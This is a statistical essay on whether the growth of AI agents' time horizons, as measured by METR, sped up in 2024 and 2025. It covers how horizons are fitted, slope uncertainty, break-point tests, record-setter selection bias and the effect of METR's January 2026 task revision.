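# Testing whether the growth of AI agents' time horizons accelerated in 2024 and 2025

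## What a time horizon is and what an acceleration would mean

METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research) is an organisation that tests what AI systems can do on their own. Its best-known measure is the time horizon. An AI agent with a time horizon of one hour has about an even chance of completing a software task that takes a skilled person an hour. Here, an agent is a language model together with a scaffold, the software that lets the model run commands on a computer and returns the results to it. The longest horizon METR had measured rose from seconds for GPT-2 (2019) to about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025). On a logarithmic plot, the growth over those years looks close to a straight line. Models from 2024 onwards seem to follow a steeper line, but it is not obvious whether growth really sped up.

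### How METR gets one number per model

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, put together 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Of these, 66 take a person seconds (for example, identifying which of four files is a shell script), 97 take from a minute to about 30 hours, and seven are machine-learning research problems of eight hours each. In the middle of the range, fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes 9 minutes, and writing a script to convert data from one format to another, with only example files as a guide, takes 56 minutes.

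METR measures how long a task takes humans by paying professionals to do it and taking the geometric mean of the successful attempts, which keeps one very slow person from dominating the figure. Where it has no usable human run, it uses an estimate. The professionals start each task without prior context, and METR's results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, compares them to a new hire or a freelancer. Someone who already knew the code would be faster, perhaps much faster. In a small test on METR's own software, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it.

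The agent then gets the same tasks. METR currently runs it six times on each one and counts every attempt as a pass or a failure. How long the agent takes does not enter into it (usually it is several times faster than the person). Kwa and colleagues then fit a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that falls from near 1 for very short tasks to near 0 for very long ones:

P(success) = σ(β × (log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

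Here t is the time the task takes a human, β sets how sharply the chance of success drops as tasks get longer, and h is the time horizon. When t equals h, the bracket is zero, and σ(0) is one half, so h is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. A regression finds the h and β that best fit the agent's record. It gives less weight to tasks from a large family of similar ones, such as 3×3 and 5×5 crosswords, because an agent that can do one can often do the others.

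Suppose an agent tries three tasks six times each. It passes a 12-minute task five times, a one-hour task three times and a five-hour task once. A curve with h = 60 minutes and β = 1, in natural logarithms, fits these results exactly. With β = 1 the formula reduces to h / (h + t), which gives 60/72 = 5/6, 60/120 = 1/2 and 60/360 = 1/6. The agent's time horizon is one hour. The curve gives an 80% success rate for 15-minute tasks, so the agent's 80% horizon is 15 minutes. For the real agents in the 2025 paper, the 80% horizon was roughly a fifth of the 50% horizon.

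Real results are much less tidy. GPT-5 has a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take humans 90 minutes to three hours, it succeeds every time on about a third, fails every time on another third, and is inconsistent on the rest. So human time predicts difficulty for an AI only loosely. The formula also assumes that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) relaxes this assumption. A standard item response model, as used in educational testing, would estimate each task's difficulty from the results themselves. METR instead sets difficulty in advance from human completion time, which lets it give its answer in hours.

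Time horizon estimates are rough. In a January note on the limits of the measure, METR (2026) put Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The interval was calculated by bootstrapping, which means recomputing the horizon on many random resamples of the data and measuring the spread of the results. For earlier models, the interval extended about a factor of two in either direction. Comparisons between two models are somewhat more precise, because models tend to succeed and fail on the same tasks.

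The 170 tasks make up METR's first suite, TH1. In January 2026 METR (2026) replaced it with a larger suite, TH1.1, which increased the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31. A third suite, TH2, dates from November 2026, the same month that *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented METR's latest evaluations.

### From horizons to a growth rate

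The second stage keeps only two facts about each model, its release date and its horizon. It also drops every model that was not a frontier model, meaning one whose horizon was the longest measured among models released up to its date. METR then draws the best straight line through the logarithm of the horizon against the date. In base 2 the slope is easy to read, because every step of one is a doubling:

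log₂(horizon) = a + s × (time in years)

The slope s is the number of doublings per year, so the doubling time in months is 12 divided by s. With a doubling time of seven months, the slope is 1.7 and the time horizon multiplies by about 3.3 each year. With a doubling time of four months, the slope is 3 and the horizon multiplies by 8 each year. Some writers prefer to give the yearly multiple. A forum post, *METR Time Horizons*, puts the recent pace at about 10 times a year, which is a doubling time of 3.6 months.

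An error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor doesn't change the slope. If every human time in the suite were twice its true value, every horizon would be too, so the whole line would sit one doubling higher and s would stay the same. But an error that affects recent models more than older ones tilts the line. In a March 2026 post on its modelling choices, METR (2026) described such an error, a mistake in the curve fitting whose correction cut recent models' horizons by up to 20% and earlier models' by less. The tilt is small, because 20% is about a third of a doubling and two years contain six doublings at the four-month pace. Uncertainty about the human times also seems to matter little for the slope. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) tried several ways of handling this uncertainty, and the doubling time always changed by less than 10%.

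In March 2025, Kwa and colleagues reported that the frontier time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and that the trend may have accelerated in 2024. They had too few models to tell an acceleration from noise, and they asked for later work to test formally for a change in slope.

### Four accounts of the same points

Time horizons may have grown exponentially with the same doubling time since 2019, with the models of 2024 and 2025 falling slightly below the trend at the start of that period and slightly above it at the end. Every horizon estimate has some error and developers release models at irregular intervals, so growth will look faster over some stretches by chance.

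The slope may instead have changed at a particular date, a breakpoint, and kept its new value since. David Rein, who co-wrote the 2025 paper, guessed, with very low confidence, that time horizons are now doubling every four months and that this trend is still an ordinary exponential (AXRP podcast, *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, 2026). A possible cause, according to Kwa and colleagues, is that around 2024 developers began to train models to act as agents by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and the training strengthens whatever led to success.

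The same cause could have produced a level shift instead, a one-off jump after which growth continues at the old pace. Kwa and colleagues raise this possibility, suggesting that the gains from agent training may have been the easy ones and that growth would slow once developers had used them up. They think it more likely that such training raises the growth rate. *METR Time Horizons* forecasts something in between, with growth of 10 times a year for now and a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of spending on computing. A jump spread over two years looks like a change of slope while it lasts, and no one can tell from the horizons alone that it is temporary until it ends.

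The remaining possibility is superexponential growth, in which the doubling time keeps getting shorter and there is no particular date at which the trend changed. Kwa and colleagues give a theoretical reason to expect this eventually. An AI that could do every task an expert can do, however long, would have an infinite time horizon. Exponential growth never reaches infinity in finite time, so growth would have to become faster than exponential before such an AI could arrive. The argument seems right, but it doesn't establish when the doubling time would start to shrink, so it is compatible with a start in 2024 or one still to come.

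These curves are hard to tell apart, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose four models come out, one every four months, with horizons of 9, 15, 29 and 50 minutes. The constant exponential doubles every seven months. The breakpoint curve doubles every four months, starting from a break at month 0. The level-shift curve doubles every seven months, with one extra doubling at month 6. On the superexponential curve, the first doubling takes five months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before.

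| | Month 0 | Month 4 | Month 8 | Month 12 | Month 24 | Month 36 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measured (invented) | 9 min | 15 min | 29 min | 50 min | | |
| Constant exponential | 12 min | 18 min | 26 min | 39 min | 2.2 h | 7 h |
| Breakpoint | 8 min | 16 min | 32 min | 64 min | 8.5 h | 68 h |
| Level shift | 8 min | 12 min | 35 min | 53 min | 2.9 h | 9 h |
| Superexponential | 8 min | 14 min | 25 min | 49 min | 9.8 h | 578 h |

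Over the first year, every curve is within about a third of each of the four points, well inside an error of a factor of two. A straight line through the four points alone has a doubling time of 4.8 months, so anyone who saw only that line would report an acceleration, even if the seven-month curve were the true one.

Another year of data would distinguish some of these curves. By month 24 the breakpoint and superexponential curves are at 8.5 hours or more, while the constant exponential and the level shift are still under three hours. But the breakpoint and superexponential curves are within 15% of each other then, and they separate clearly only in the third year. (The superexponential curve becomes infinite at month 50, because its ever-shorter doublings all fit before then.) The level shift and the constant exponential run parallel after the jump, so only a good set of models from before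 the jump can tell them apart. Rein says in the interview that "it is really hard to distinguish between different kinds of model fits."

### Why the slope matters more than the level

Kwa and colleagues use the example of OpenAI's model o1, which had a horizon of 39 minutes, about eight doublings short of a working month (167 hours). If the horizon doubles every 218 days, AI agents will reach a working month 4.8 years after o1. That date would be one doubling, or 0.6 years, later if o1's true horizon were only half as long, but 4.8 years later if the doubling time were twice as long.

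Starting from a five-hour horizon in November 2025, a seven-month doubling time gives about 16 hours after one year and 54 after two, while a four-month doubling time gives 40 and 320. The horizon would reach one working month in the autumn of 2028 at the slower rate and in the summer of 2027 at the faster one. If there was only a level shift, a one-time jump that has already happened, the slower projection would apply, because the five-hour starting point would already include the jump.

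Forecasters have had to predict time horizons without knowing which growth trend will hold. In January 2026, the long-run trend implied a horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. Cotra (2026) recalls in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that, because the recent doubling time might be shorter, she set her median forecast at 24 hours and her 80th percentile at around 40 hours, the horizon that a four-month doubling time would give. Forecasts vary far more if growth is superexponential. In the AI Futures timelines model, which METR's January note uses as an example, changing a single parameter for how quickly the doublings shorten can move the predicted arrival of the first fully automated coder from 2028 to 2050.

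Waiting a year may not show which forecast was right, because METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable on TH1.1. The forecast for November 2026 is almost exactly 16 hours if the time horizon doubles every seven months, and well above that if it doubles every four.

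## How much a handful of models can show about a change of slope

According to *METR Time Horizons*, METR based its first suggestion that growth had sped up in 2024 on only six models. In a later version of METR's paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) have seven frontier models from 2024 and 2025, and they say they have low confidence in the recent trend because that number is so small. How low their confidence should be can be partly calculated.

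### The standard error of a slope

The straight line that best fits a set of models has the slope

s = Σ(xᵢ − x̄) yᵢ / Σ(xᵢ − x̄)²

where xᵢ is the release date of a model, x̄ is the average release date and yᵢ is the base-2 logarithm of the model's horizon. So the slope is a weighted sum of the log horizons, and a model's weight is proportional to the distance between its release date and the average date. Suppose each yᵢ misses the true line by a random amount with standard deviation d, independently of the others. The variance of a weighted sum is d² times the sum of the squared weights, which here comes to d² / Σ(xᵢ − x̄)². The square root of that is the standard error, the typical size of the error in the slope:

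standard error of s = d / √Σ(xᵢ − x̄)²

Analysts have to estimate d from the residuals, the vertical distances between the points and the fitted line. The 95% interval is s plus or minus the standard error times a multiplier from Student's t distribution. The multiplier is about 2 for a long series but 2.78 for six points, because six points give only a rough estimate of the scatter.

Suppose six models are released at even intervals over 14 months, with a fitted doubling time of four months (s = 3) and a scatter of half a doubling, or a factor of 1.4. That scatter is a reasonable first guess because METR's intervals for single models have usually reached a factor of two either way, which is one doubling, or about two standard deviations. The release dates lie 1.4, 4.2 and 7 months on either side of the average. The square root of the sum of their squares (137.2) is 11.7 months, so the standard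 error is 0.5 / 11.7 = 0.043 doublings per month, or 0.51 per year. Multiplying by 2.78 gives a slope of 3 ± 1.42, which means a doubling time between 2.7 and 7.6 months, a range that just includes seven months.

With eleven models over two years the interval shrinks to between 3.4 and 4.9 months. Most of the improvement comes from the longer period:

| Models | Time span | Standard error (doublings per year) | 95% interval for the doubling time |
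|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 14 months | 0.51 | 2.7 to 7.6 months |
| 11 | 14 months | 0.41 | 3.1 to 5.8 months |
| 6 | 24 months | 0.30 | 3.1 to 5.5 months |
| 11 | 24 months | 0.24 | 3.4 to 4.9 months |

For evenly spaced models, doubling the time span halves the standard error, while doubling the number of models cuts it by less than 30%. Even that reduction assumes that each new model's error is independent. Three versions of the same base model released in one quarter add much less evidence than three independent models would. Release dates also add scatter. If horizons double every four months and a developer holds a model back for two months, its point lands half a doubling lower relative to the trend than it would have without the delay.

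Real models have scattered around their trend line by less than half a doubling. On METR's first suite, six models that set records between May 2024 and April 2025 had horizons of 9 minutes (GPT-4o), 18 and 29 minutes (the June and October versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet), 39 minutes (o1), 56 minutes (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) and 94 minutes (o3). A line through them has a doubling time of 3.8 months and a scatter of a quarter of a doubling. The formula gives an interval of 3.0 to 5.2 months, which excludes seven months. At face value this is decent evidence of a faster pace, but the formula leaves out several sources of error, and a small scatter can itself be misleading.

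### The earlier slope and the date of the break

The seven-month doubling time is also an estimate. When two slopes come from separate sets of models, the standard error of their difference is the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors. If five earlier models were released at even intervals over 56 months, again with a scatter of half a doubling, their slope would have a standard error of 0.14. Combining that with the 0.51 for the six later models gives 0.53. The earlier slope adds little to the uncertainty because its models cover almost five years.

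This treats the oldest points as slightly more reliable than they are. In its January note, METR says it doesn't matter for the result whether GPT-2's horizon is 0.5 seconds or 3 seconds. That is reasonable for a line through the whole period, but less so for a change of slope, because GPT-2 is the earliest of only a few early models. In the five-model example, moving the first horizon from 3 seconds to 0.5 raises the early slope by 0.44 doublings per year. The gap between a seven-month and a four-month doubling time is 1.29 doublings per year, so about a third of the acceleration would disappear.

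Without GPT-2, the slopes of the two invented groups differ by 1.29 with a standard error of 0.53, a ratio of 2.43. Eleven points give a better estimate of the scatter than six, so the multiplier falls to 2.36 and the difference is just significant at the 5% level. That conclusion holds only if the analyst chose the date of the break before seeing the data. Analysts of time horizons saw the plotted points turn upwards around the start of 2024 and then compared the slopes on either side. Any noisy series has some date at which it seems to bend most, and an ordinary test at that date does not correct for having searched for it.

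Andrews (1993), in *Tests for Parameter Instability and Structural Change with Unknown Change Point*, worked out how to allow for it. The usual distributions don't apply because the break date is a parameter that exists only if the trend changed. Andrews's method computes the test statistic (here the square of the ratio above) at every candidate date and compares the largest result with the largest value that a constant trend would produce by chance. Andrews (2003) published corrected critical values, the thresholds that the statistic has to exceed, under the same title. When one coefficient may change, the 5% threshold is 3.79 for a single date fixed at the midpoint, 7.47 for a search over the middle 40% of the data, 8.68 for the middle 70% and 9.71 for the middle 90%. The invented example's statistic, 2.43² = 5.9, exceeds the threshold for the fixed date but not those for the searches.

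A threshold of 8.68 corresponds to an ordinary p-value of about 0.003. The p-value is the probability of a result at least this extreme if nothing had changed. Testing the six real models against a fixed seven-month line gives a p-value of about 0.01, which passes the ordinary test but narrowly fails the stricter one. I would not draw a conclusion from the difference between 0.01 and 0.003.

 

Andrews's thresholds are valid for long series and, strictly speaking, only when the explanatory variable has no trend. Here the explanatory variable is calendar time, which does have one. With only a dozen models, it is safer to simulate thousands of series with a constant trend and random noise at the real release dates, find the best break in each, and count how often it improves the fit at least as much as the best break in the real data.

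Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, ran simulations of this kind for a different measure, a capability score that combines many benchmarks. They fitted two joined lines, estimated the break point from the data, and counted an acceleration when the later slope exceeded the earlier one by a set ratio. On artificial data with no acceleration, this method detected one 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% depending on the noise and the length of the observation window. Part of the high rate arises because the ratio was not calibrated to a chosen false-positive rate. The rest arises, as one would expect, because slopes fitted to short segments after a freely chosen break vary greatly.

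Testing only models released after March 2025 avoids part of this problem, because METR had already suggested by then that the slope changed in 2024, so the date was not chosen to fit those models. But Claude Opus 4.5 came out only eight months after that suggestion, and a slope fitted to eight months of models has a very large standard error.

### Errors that the models share

The formula also assumes that errors are independent, but every model takes the same test. TH1.1 has 228 tasks in 79 families. METR's curve fitting treats an agent's results as independent once the human time of each task is known, an assumption that Nguyen and Fithian, in their paper on the validity of time horizons, call "certainly wrong". Six runs per task give more than a thousand results per model, but more runs can't make up for a small or unusual set of tasks. Models also tend to pass and fail the same tasks.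 Kwa and colleagues found an average correlation of about 0.73 between models' results. If the two-hour tasks in the suite are easy for their length, every model with a horizon near two hours will look better than it is.

Kwa and colleagues trust the slope more than any single horizon, because an error that multiplies all horizons equally cancels out of the slope. Errors cancel less completely over a short recent period. GPT-4o's horizon depends mostly on tasks that take a person minutes, and Claude Opus 4.5's on tasks that take hours, so a lucky draw of long tasks raises only the later model's horizon. Suppose that in the six-model case such an error grows evenly from zero for the first model to half a doubling for the last. It would add 0.43 doublings per year to the measured growth, and a true doubling time of 4.7 months would be measured as four. The points would lie exactly as close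 to the line as before, so the error couldn't be detected from the scatter or the standard error.

When METR changed its tasks from TH1 to TH1.1, the measured horizons of two 2023 versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. The horizons of five 2025 models (Claude 3.7 Sonnet, o3, Claude Opus 4, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5) all rose, by between 7% and 55%. If the errors were independent, one would expect both rises and falls in each group. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty.

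METR's published intervals for the doubling time account for shared tasks, because the bootstrap resamples task families, tasks and runs and applies each new draw to all models at once. They show how far the estimate might move with an entirely new set of tasks. But the bootstrap keeps the list of models fixed, so it leaves out the chance variation in which models came out and when. The regression formula includes the scatter between models but leaves out the error they share from being tested on the same tasks. An interval should include both sources of uncertainty, which would make it wider than either of these.

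Uncertainty about the human times widens the interval a little more. Including it made the intervals for single horizons 14% wider in ErnestScribbler's reanalysis. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a Bayesian reanalysis of TH1.1, puts the doubling time at 4.3 months (interval 3.7 to 5.1) if growth is exponential, which is close to the eleven-model case above. According to the post, its intervals are too narrow because it treats the human times as known.

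### Record-setters and the newest model

METR's rule of fitting the trend only to record-setters makes sense for studying the frontier, but it favours lucky models. Of two equally good models, one may be included and the other left out only because the first did better on the tasks by chance.

Counting only record-setting models inflates measured horizons more when models come out close together. Suppose the true doubling time is seven months and two successive models have independent measurement errors with a standard deviation of half a doubling. If they come out 14 months apart, the second is two doublings better and sets a record almost every time, so selection hardly affects its measured horizon. If they come out 2.4 months apart, the second is only a third of a doubling better. It sets a record 69% of the time, and when it does, its measured horizon is on average 0.18 doublings, or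 14%, too long. Frontier models came out a year or more apart around 2020 and a few months apart in 2024 and 2025, so counting only record-setters raises recent points relative to old ones, which looks like an acceleration.

Over two years, a selection bias of 0.18 doublings adds only 0.09 doublings per year to the slope, whereas going from a seven-month to a four-month doubling time adds 1.29. The bias is larger when a model has to beat several earlier models instead of one, and smaller when models share errors, because shared errors cancel in the comparison. Selection seems very unlikely to explain most of the change.

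Selecting only record-setting models probably distorts the error bars more. The fit excludes any model that measures below the previous record, so the remaining points can only go up, and they lie closer to a rising line than the full set would. This may partly explain why the six real models scatter so little. The list of candidates is also incomplete. METR warns readers not to treat its results as a full record of the most capable models, and it has skipped some releases for lack of capacity. For TH1.1, it re-estimated 14 of the 33 models it had measured on TH1, which reduced the number of record-setters from 17 to 11.

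The models at either end of the period have the most influence on the slope. In the six-model case, if the last horizon is twice its true value, the slope is too high by 0.61 doublings per year, and a doubling time of five months looks like four. The same error in one of the two middle models changes the slope by only 0.12. An error in the last point is hard to spot because the line moves about halfway towards the point, leaving a residual of less than half the error. The newest model is also usually the one METR can measure least well, since the suite has few tasks long enough for it to fail. On TH1, the upper bound for Claude Opus 4.5 was 4.4 times the estimate.

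The doubling time estimated from the six real models changes little when one model is left out. It rises from 3.8 months to 4.0 without o3, and to 4.3 without GPT-4o.

Kwa and colleagues also report that o3 lies above the long-run trend, with a p-value of 0.006. If they singled it out because it was the newest model, that p-value needs no correction. If they chose it because it was unusually high among their 12 frontier models, the chance that at least one of 12 would be that high is about 7%. Either way, one high point can't show whether the slope steepened or the time horizon jumped once. The forum post *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* estimated a doubling time of around 135 days for 2025, compared with 210 historically, but noted that a one-time jump at o3, followed by growth near the old rate, would also fit the data.

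### When a test finds no change

Finding no significant difference between the six invented models' doubling time and seven months would not show that the trend was constant. The interval ran from 2.7 to 7.6 months, so a test on the same data would not reject a doubling time of three months either.

The power of a test is the probability that it detects a change that really happened. It depends on the size of the change divided by the standard error, here 1.29 / 0.51 = 2.5. With six points and a 5% threshold, the power is about 48%, so if horizons really had begun to double every four months, a test on six such models would miss the change about half the time. With the stricter threshold of 0.003, which allows for a search over break dates, the power drops to about 6%. According to the manual of the statistics program Stata, tests that search for the largest statistic also have much less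 power than tests that average the statistic over all candidate dates.

With eleven models over two years, the power is much higher, above 99% at the ordinary threshold and about 87% at the strict one. Less scatter helps about as much. If the scatter is a quarter of a doubling instead of a half, even six models over 14 months give a power of about 95% at the ordinary threshold. Noise also mattered in the simulations by Ho and colleagues, where raising it from half their baseline to four times the baseline made detection take 4.1 times as long on average. The size of the acceleration made little difference.

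To show that the trend stayed constant, the whole interval for the doubling time has to lie within a range that counts as unchanged, say six to eight months. Failing to detect a change is not enough. If the six invented models had given a doubling time of exactly seven months, the interval would have run from 3.8 to 41 months, which includes four months. Eleven models over two years, also at exactly seven months, would give an interval of 5.3 to 10.2 months, which excludes four months but is still too wide to show that nothing had changed.

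## The doubling times METR published and the models behind them

METR found that time horizons grew quickly among the 2024 models before it had a long-run trend to compare this with. In exploratory work for the 2025 paper, Kwa and colleagues tested nine models from 2023 and 2024 on tasks that take a person a minute or more. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet added, the time horizon doubled about every six months (191 days), but among the 2024 models alone it doubled about every three months. They thought no forecast from such data would be robust, partly because only two of the models came from 2023. GPT-3 failed all of these tasks, so to extend the trend further back, they wrote 66 very short tasks on which they could measure GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. They estimated a doubling time of 212 days for 2019 to early 2025, with a 95% interval of 171 to 249.

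The paper treats the closeness of 191 and 212 days as support for the long-run trend, but it is weak evidence about whether the pace changed along the way. From GPT-4 (5.4 minutes, March 2023) to GPT-4o (9.2 minutes, May 2024), the horizon grew by less than one doubling in 14 months. It then grew by 2.7 doublings in the nine months to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which the paper put at 59 minutes. Over the two periods combined, the doubling time was 207 days, close to the long-run figure. A fit that starts in 2024 therefore starts at the end of a slow period, and some of its steepness may reflect a return to the long-run trend.

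### The six models in the first paper

Five of the six models in the paper's 2024–2025 segment are GPT-4o, the two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The sixth seems to be Claude 3 Opus (March 2024), which an appendix lists among the 11 frontier models, although its time horizon of 6.4 minutes was shorter than the 8.5 minutes of GPT-4's November 2023 version. If the segment includes only models that set a record, the sixth is o1-preview instead. The choice hardly affects the doubling time, which is 112 days for a straight line through the six with Claude 3 Opus and 118 days for a line through the other five alone.

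The paper gives a doubling time of 104 days for the 2024 models on the full suite. In a later evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR described the original paper's recent trend as a four-month doubling time. These figures all come from the same few models, so their agreement adds no evidence.

Kwa and colleagues said only that growth may have accelerated, citing o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which lay above the long-run trend line. In their announcement of the paper, they were "fairly confident" only that the rate was between one and four doublings per year. That is a doubling time of three to 12 months, a range that includes both a steady seven-month trend and a speed-up to four months. They also noted that fitting only the 2024 and 2025 models made the forecast date for AI agents completing month-long tasks about 2.5 years earlier.

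The gap also remained when the method changed. When Kwa and colleagues gave partial credit on tasks instead of counting each attempt as a pass or a failure, recent models were still above the trend, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon rose to nearly two hours. They think the slope from this version is probably too steep, because longer tasks more often allow partial credit. Other variations used different weights for families of similar tasks, the best or worst human time on each task, or the estimated date of a model's training in place of its release date. All of these variations reprocess results from the same models, so they can't rule out that the six were above the trend by chance.

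### What the models of 2025 added

After Claude 3.7 Sonnet, five more models set records on TH1 before the end of 2025: o3 (94 minutes, April), Grok 4 (109 minutes, July), GPT-5 (2 hours 17 minutes, August), GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (2 hours 42 minutes, November) and Claude Opus 4.5 (4 hours 49 minutes, November). METR also measured several models that did not set records, including Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. In its progress report for June to August, METR (2025) wrote only that capabilities "may have recently advanced even faster than the long-term trend".

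Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, split the series by year that August. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* gives doubling times of 135 days for 2025, around 185 days for 2024 and 210 days for the historical trend. The two yearly figures depend on very few measurements, and comparing one pair of models for each year gives similar results. From o1 in December 2024 to GPT-5, the horizon grew by 1.8 doublings in 245 days, which is 135 days per doubling. From the November 2023 version of GPT-4 to o1, the same calculation gives about 180 days.

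The same numbers fit Greenblatt's alternative reading, a one-time jump at o3. The doubling time was about 105 days between o1 and o3 and about 205 days between o3 and GPT-5, which is almost the historical rate. The yearly split also depends on the date given to o3. Greenblatt used public release dates, which put o3 in April 2025, but OpenAI had announced the model and shown early results in December 2024. With the December date, the doubling time would be about 118 days for 2024 and about 415 days for 2025 up to GPT-5, so 2024 would be the fast year and 2025 a very slow one. April is probably the better date, because the model OpenAI released then was not the same version, but the yearly estimates are weak evidence if changing one date alters them this much.

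GPT-5.1-Codex-Max also did not show whether the seven-month or the four-month trend was right. Its horizon fell between the two trends' predictions and, according to METR, within the 95% interval of both. To check how far a few bad tasks might distort the comparison with GPT-5, METR removed seven that looked broken or unfair, which raised both models' horizons by about 28%. Because such errors affect both models, METR could call the new one an on-trend improvement even though the interval for its horizon ran from 75 minutes to almost six hours.

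A line through the five record-setters from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max has a doubling time of 187 days, about six months, so until late November the record-setters of 2025 alone showed little sign of a four-month doubling time. Adding Claude Opus 4.5, which came out five days after GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and had a horizon 1.8 times as long, shortens the doubling time to 150 days. A later post, Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, puts the doubling time for 2025 at roughly 3.5 months, compared with 4.4 months in the August estimate.

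### The revision of January 2026

TH1.1 changed the tasks, the software that runs them and the list of models at the same time. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53 of those it kept. It changed the description or scoring of 27 tasks, the estimate of human time for 13, and both for another 13. Only 102 of the original 170 tasks were unchanged. METR re-ran only 14 of its 33 models, leaving out those it could no longer access, those that had been far from the frontier, and those, such as GPT-2 and GPT-3, that would have needed a heavily modified scaffold.

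METR published these doubling times, in days, with 95% intervals where it gave them:

| Models included | TH1 | TH1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| All years | 195.8 [162, 223] | 196.5 (partly TH1 data) |
| Released since 2023 | 165.3 [129, 211] | 130.8 [107, 161] |
| Released since 2024 | 108.9 | 88.6 |

The match in the top row is weaker evidence than it looks, because the 196.5 days is not a second measurement of the early trend. METR re-ran no model from before 2023, so its estimate for the whole period combines the old horizons of GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 with new horizons for later models. This is reasonable, since all the added tasks come from the collection of longer tasks, which GPT-3 failed anyway. METR notes that the combined series is slightly less straight than the old one.

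METR describes progress since 2023 as 20% more rapid under TH1.1. That is roughly the fall in the doubling time. In doublings per year, the slope rose by 26%, from 2.2 to 2.8. (With models up to April 2026, METR's results file gives about 188 days for all years and 129 since 2023, according to the tracker by Poleg.)

The slope rose because the estimated horizons of the March and November 2023 versions of GPT-4 fell to 3.5 and 3.6 minutes, while those of o3, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 rose to 121, 214 and 320 minutes. GPT-4o's horizon fell from 9.2 minutes to about 5, which strongly affects the fit since 2024 because GPT-4o came well before most of the other models in it. A fit to only GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, o3, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 gives a doubling time of 113 days with the old horizons and 90 with the new ones, close to METR's 109 and 89 for the full set. The drop in GPT-4o's horizon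 accounts for about 70% of the change in slope in this five-model fit.

METR attributes the changes in horizons mainly to the new tasks and to chance differences between runs, and to a lesser extent to its move from Vivaria, its own evaluation software, to Inspect, a framework built by the UK AI Security Institute. The causes of the drop in GPT-4o's horizon are hard to separate, because the share due to each change depends on which is made first. Changing only the software cut the horizon from 9.2 to 6.0 minutes, changing only the tasks cut it to about 6, and changing both cut it to about 5. METR found that GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better on the old tasks in Vivaria than in Inspect, probably because Vivaria's scaffold and prompts suited them. Some of the extra steepness since 2024 may therefore come from running an old model in a setup that suits it less well.

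The revision also changed which part of 2025 looks fast. The table gives the doubling time, in days, implied by each pair of models:

| From | To | Days apart | TH1 | TH1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | o3 | 51 | 68 | 50 |
| o3 | GPT-5 | 113 | 204 | 137 |
| GPT-5 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 109 | 102 | 188 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Claude Opus 4.5 | 273 | 115 | 113 |

The two suites show almost the same growth over the full nine months. On the old suite, TH1, growth slows after o3 and picks up again with Claude Opus 4.5, while on the new one, TH1.1, it slows step by step. The slowdown that Greenblatt saw between o3 and GPT-5 is much milder on TH1.1. From o3 to Claude Opus 4.5, the doubling time is 137 days on TH1 and 158 days on TH1.1. Both are shorter than the historical doubling time, which is some evidence against the idea that growth jumped once and then returned to its old pace.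 But this comparison rests on only two models, and the TH1.1 interval for Claude Opus 4.5 runs from 170 to 729 minutes.

METR did not present any of this as proof of an acceleration. Its announcement of TH1.1, which gives the 89-day figure, also describes the growth measured over 2025 as "consistent with historical trends". A week earlier, in a note on the limits of the measure, METR had named the long-run slope, one doubling every six to seven months, as one of the most important numbers to estimate. It added that it could be misjudging the degree of acceleration in 2025, because most of the longer tasks have no measured human time. In TH1.1, 26 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more lack one.

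### What the published intervals leave out

METR's bootstrap keeps the list of models fixed, so the bracketed intervals in its table leave out the uncertainty that comes from having few models. The original paper addresses this uncertainty in a separate analysis, which is easy to overlook because it reports dates instead of doubling times.

In that analysis, Kwa and colleagues perturbed their data 10,000 times for each source of error and worked out when the horizon would reach one working month. They resampled the tasks, runs and models, and varied the curve-fitting choices and the human times. The tasks and runs contributed most of the uncertainty about the long-run trend. With all the sources combined, the 80% interval for the date on that trend ran from late 2028 to early 2031. The same analysis of the 2024–2025 trend put half the probability in 2027 and early 2028.

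Resampling is a crude method with only six models. A random draw of six, with repeats allowed, contains four different models on average, and a third of the draws leave out Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Every draw comes from the same six models, so if most of them scored well by chance, or if their release dates happened to make growth look fast, nearly all the draws will show it too. With so few models, an interval made this way tends to be too narrow.

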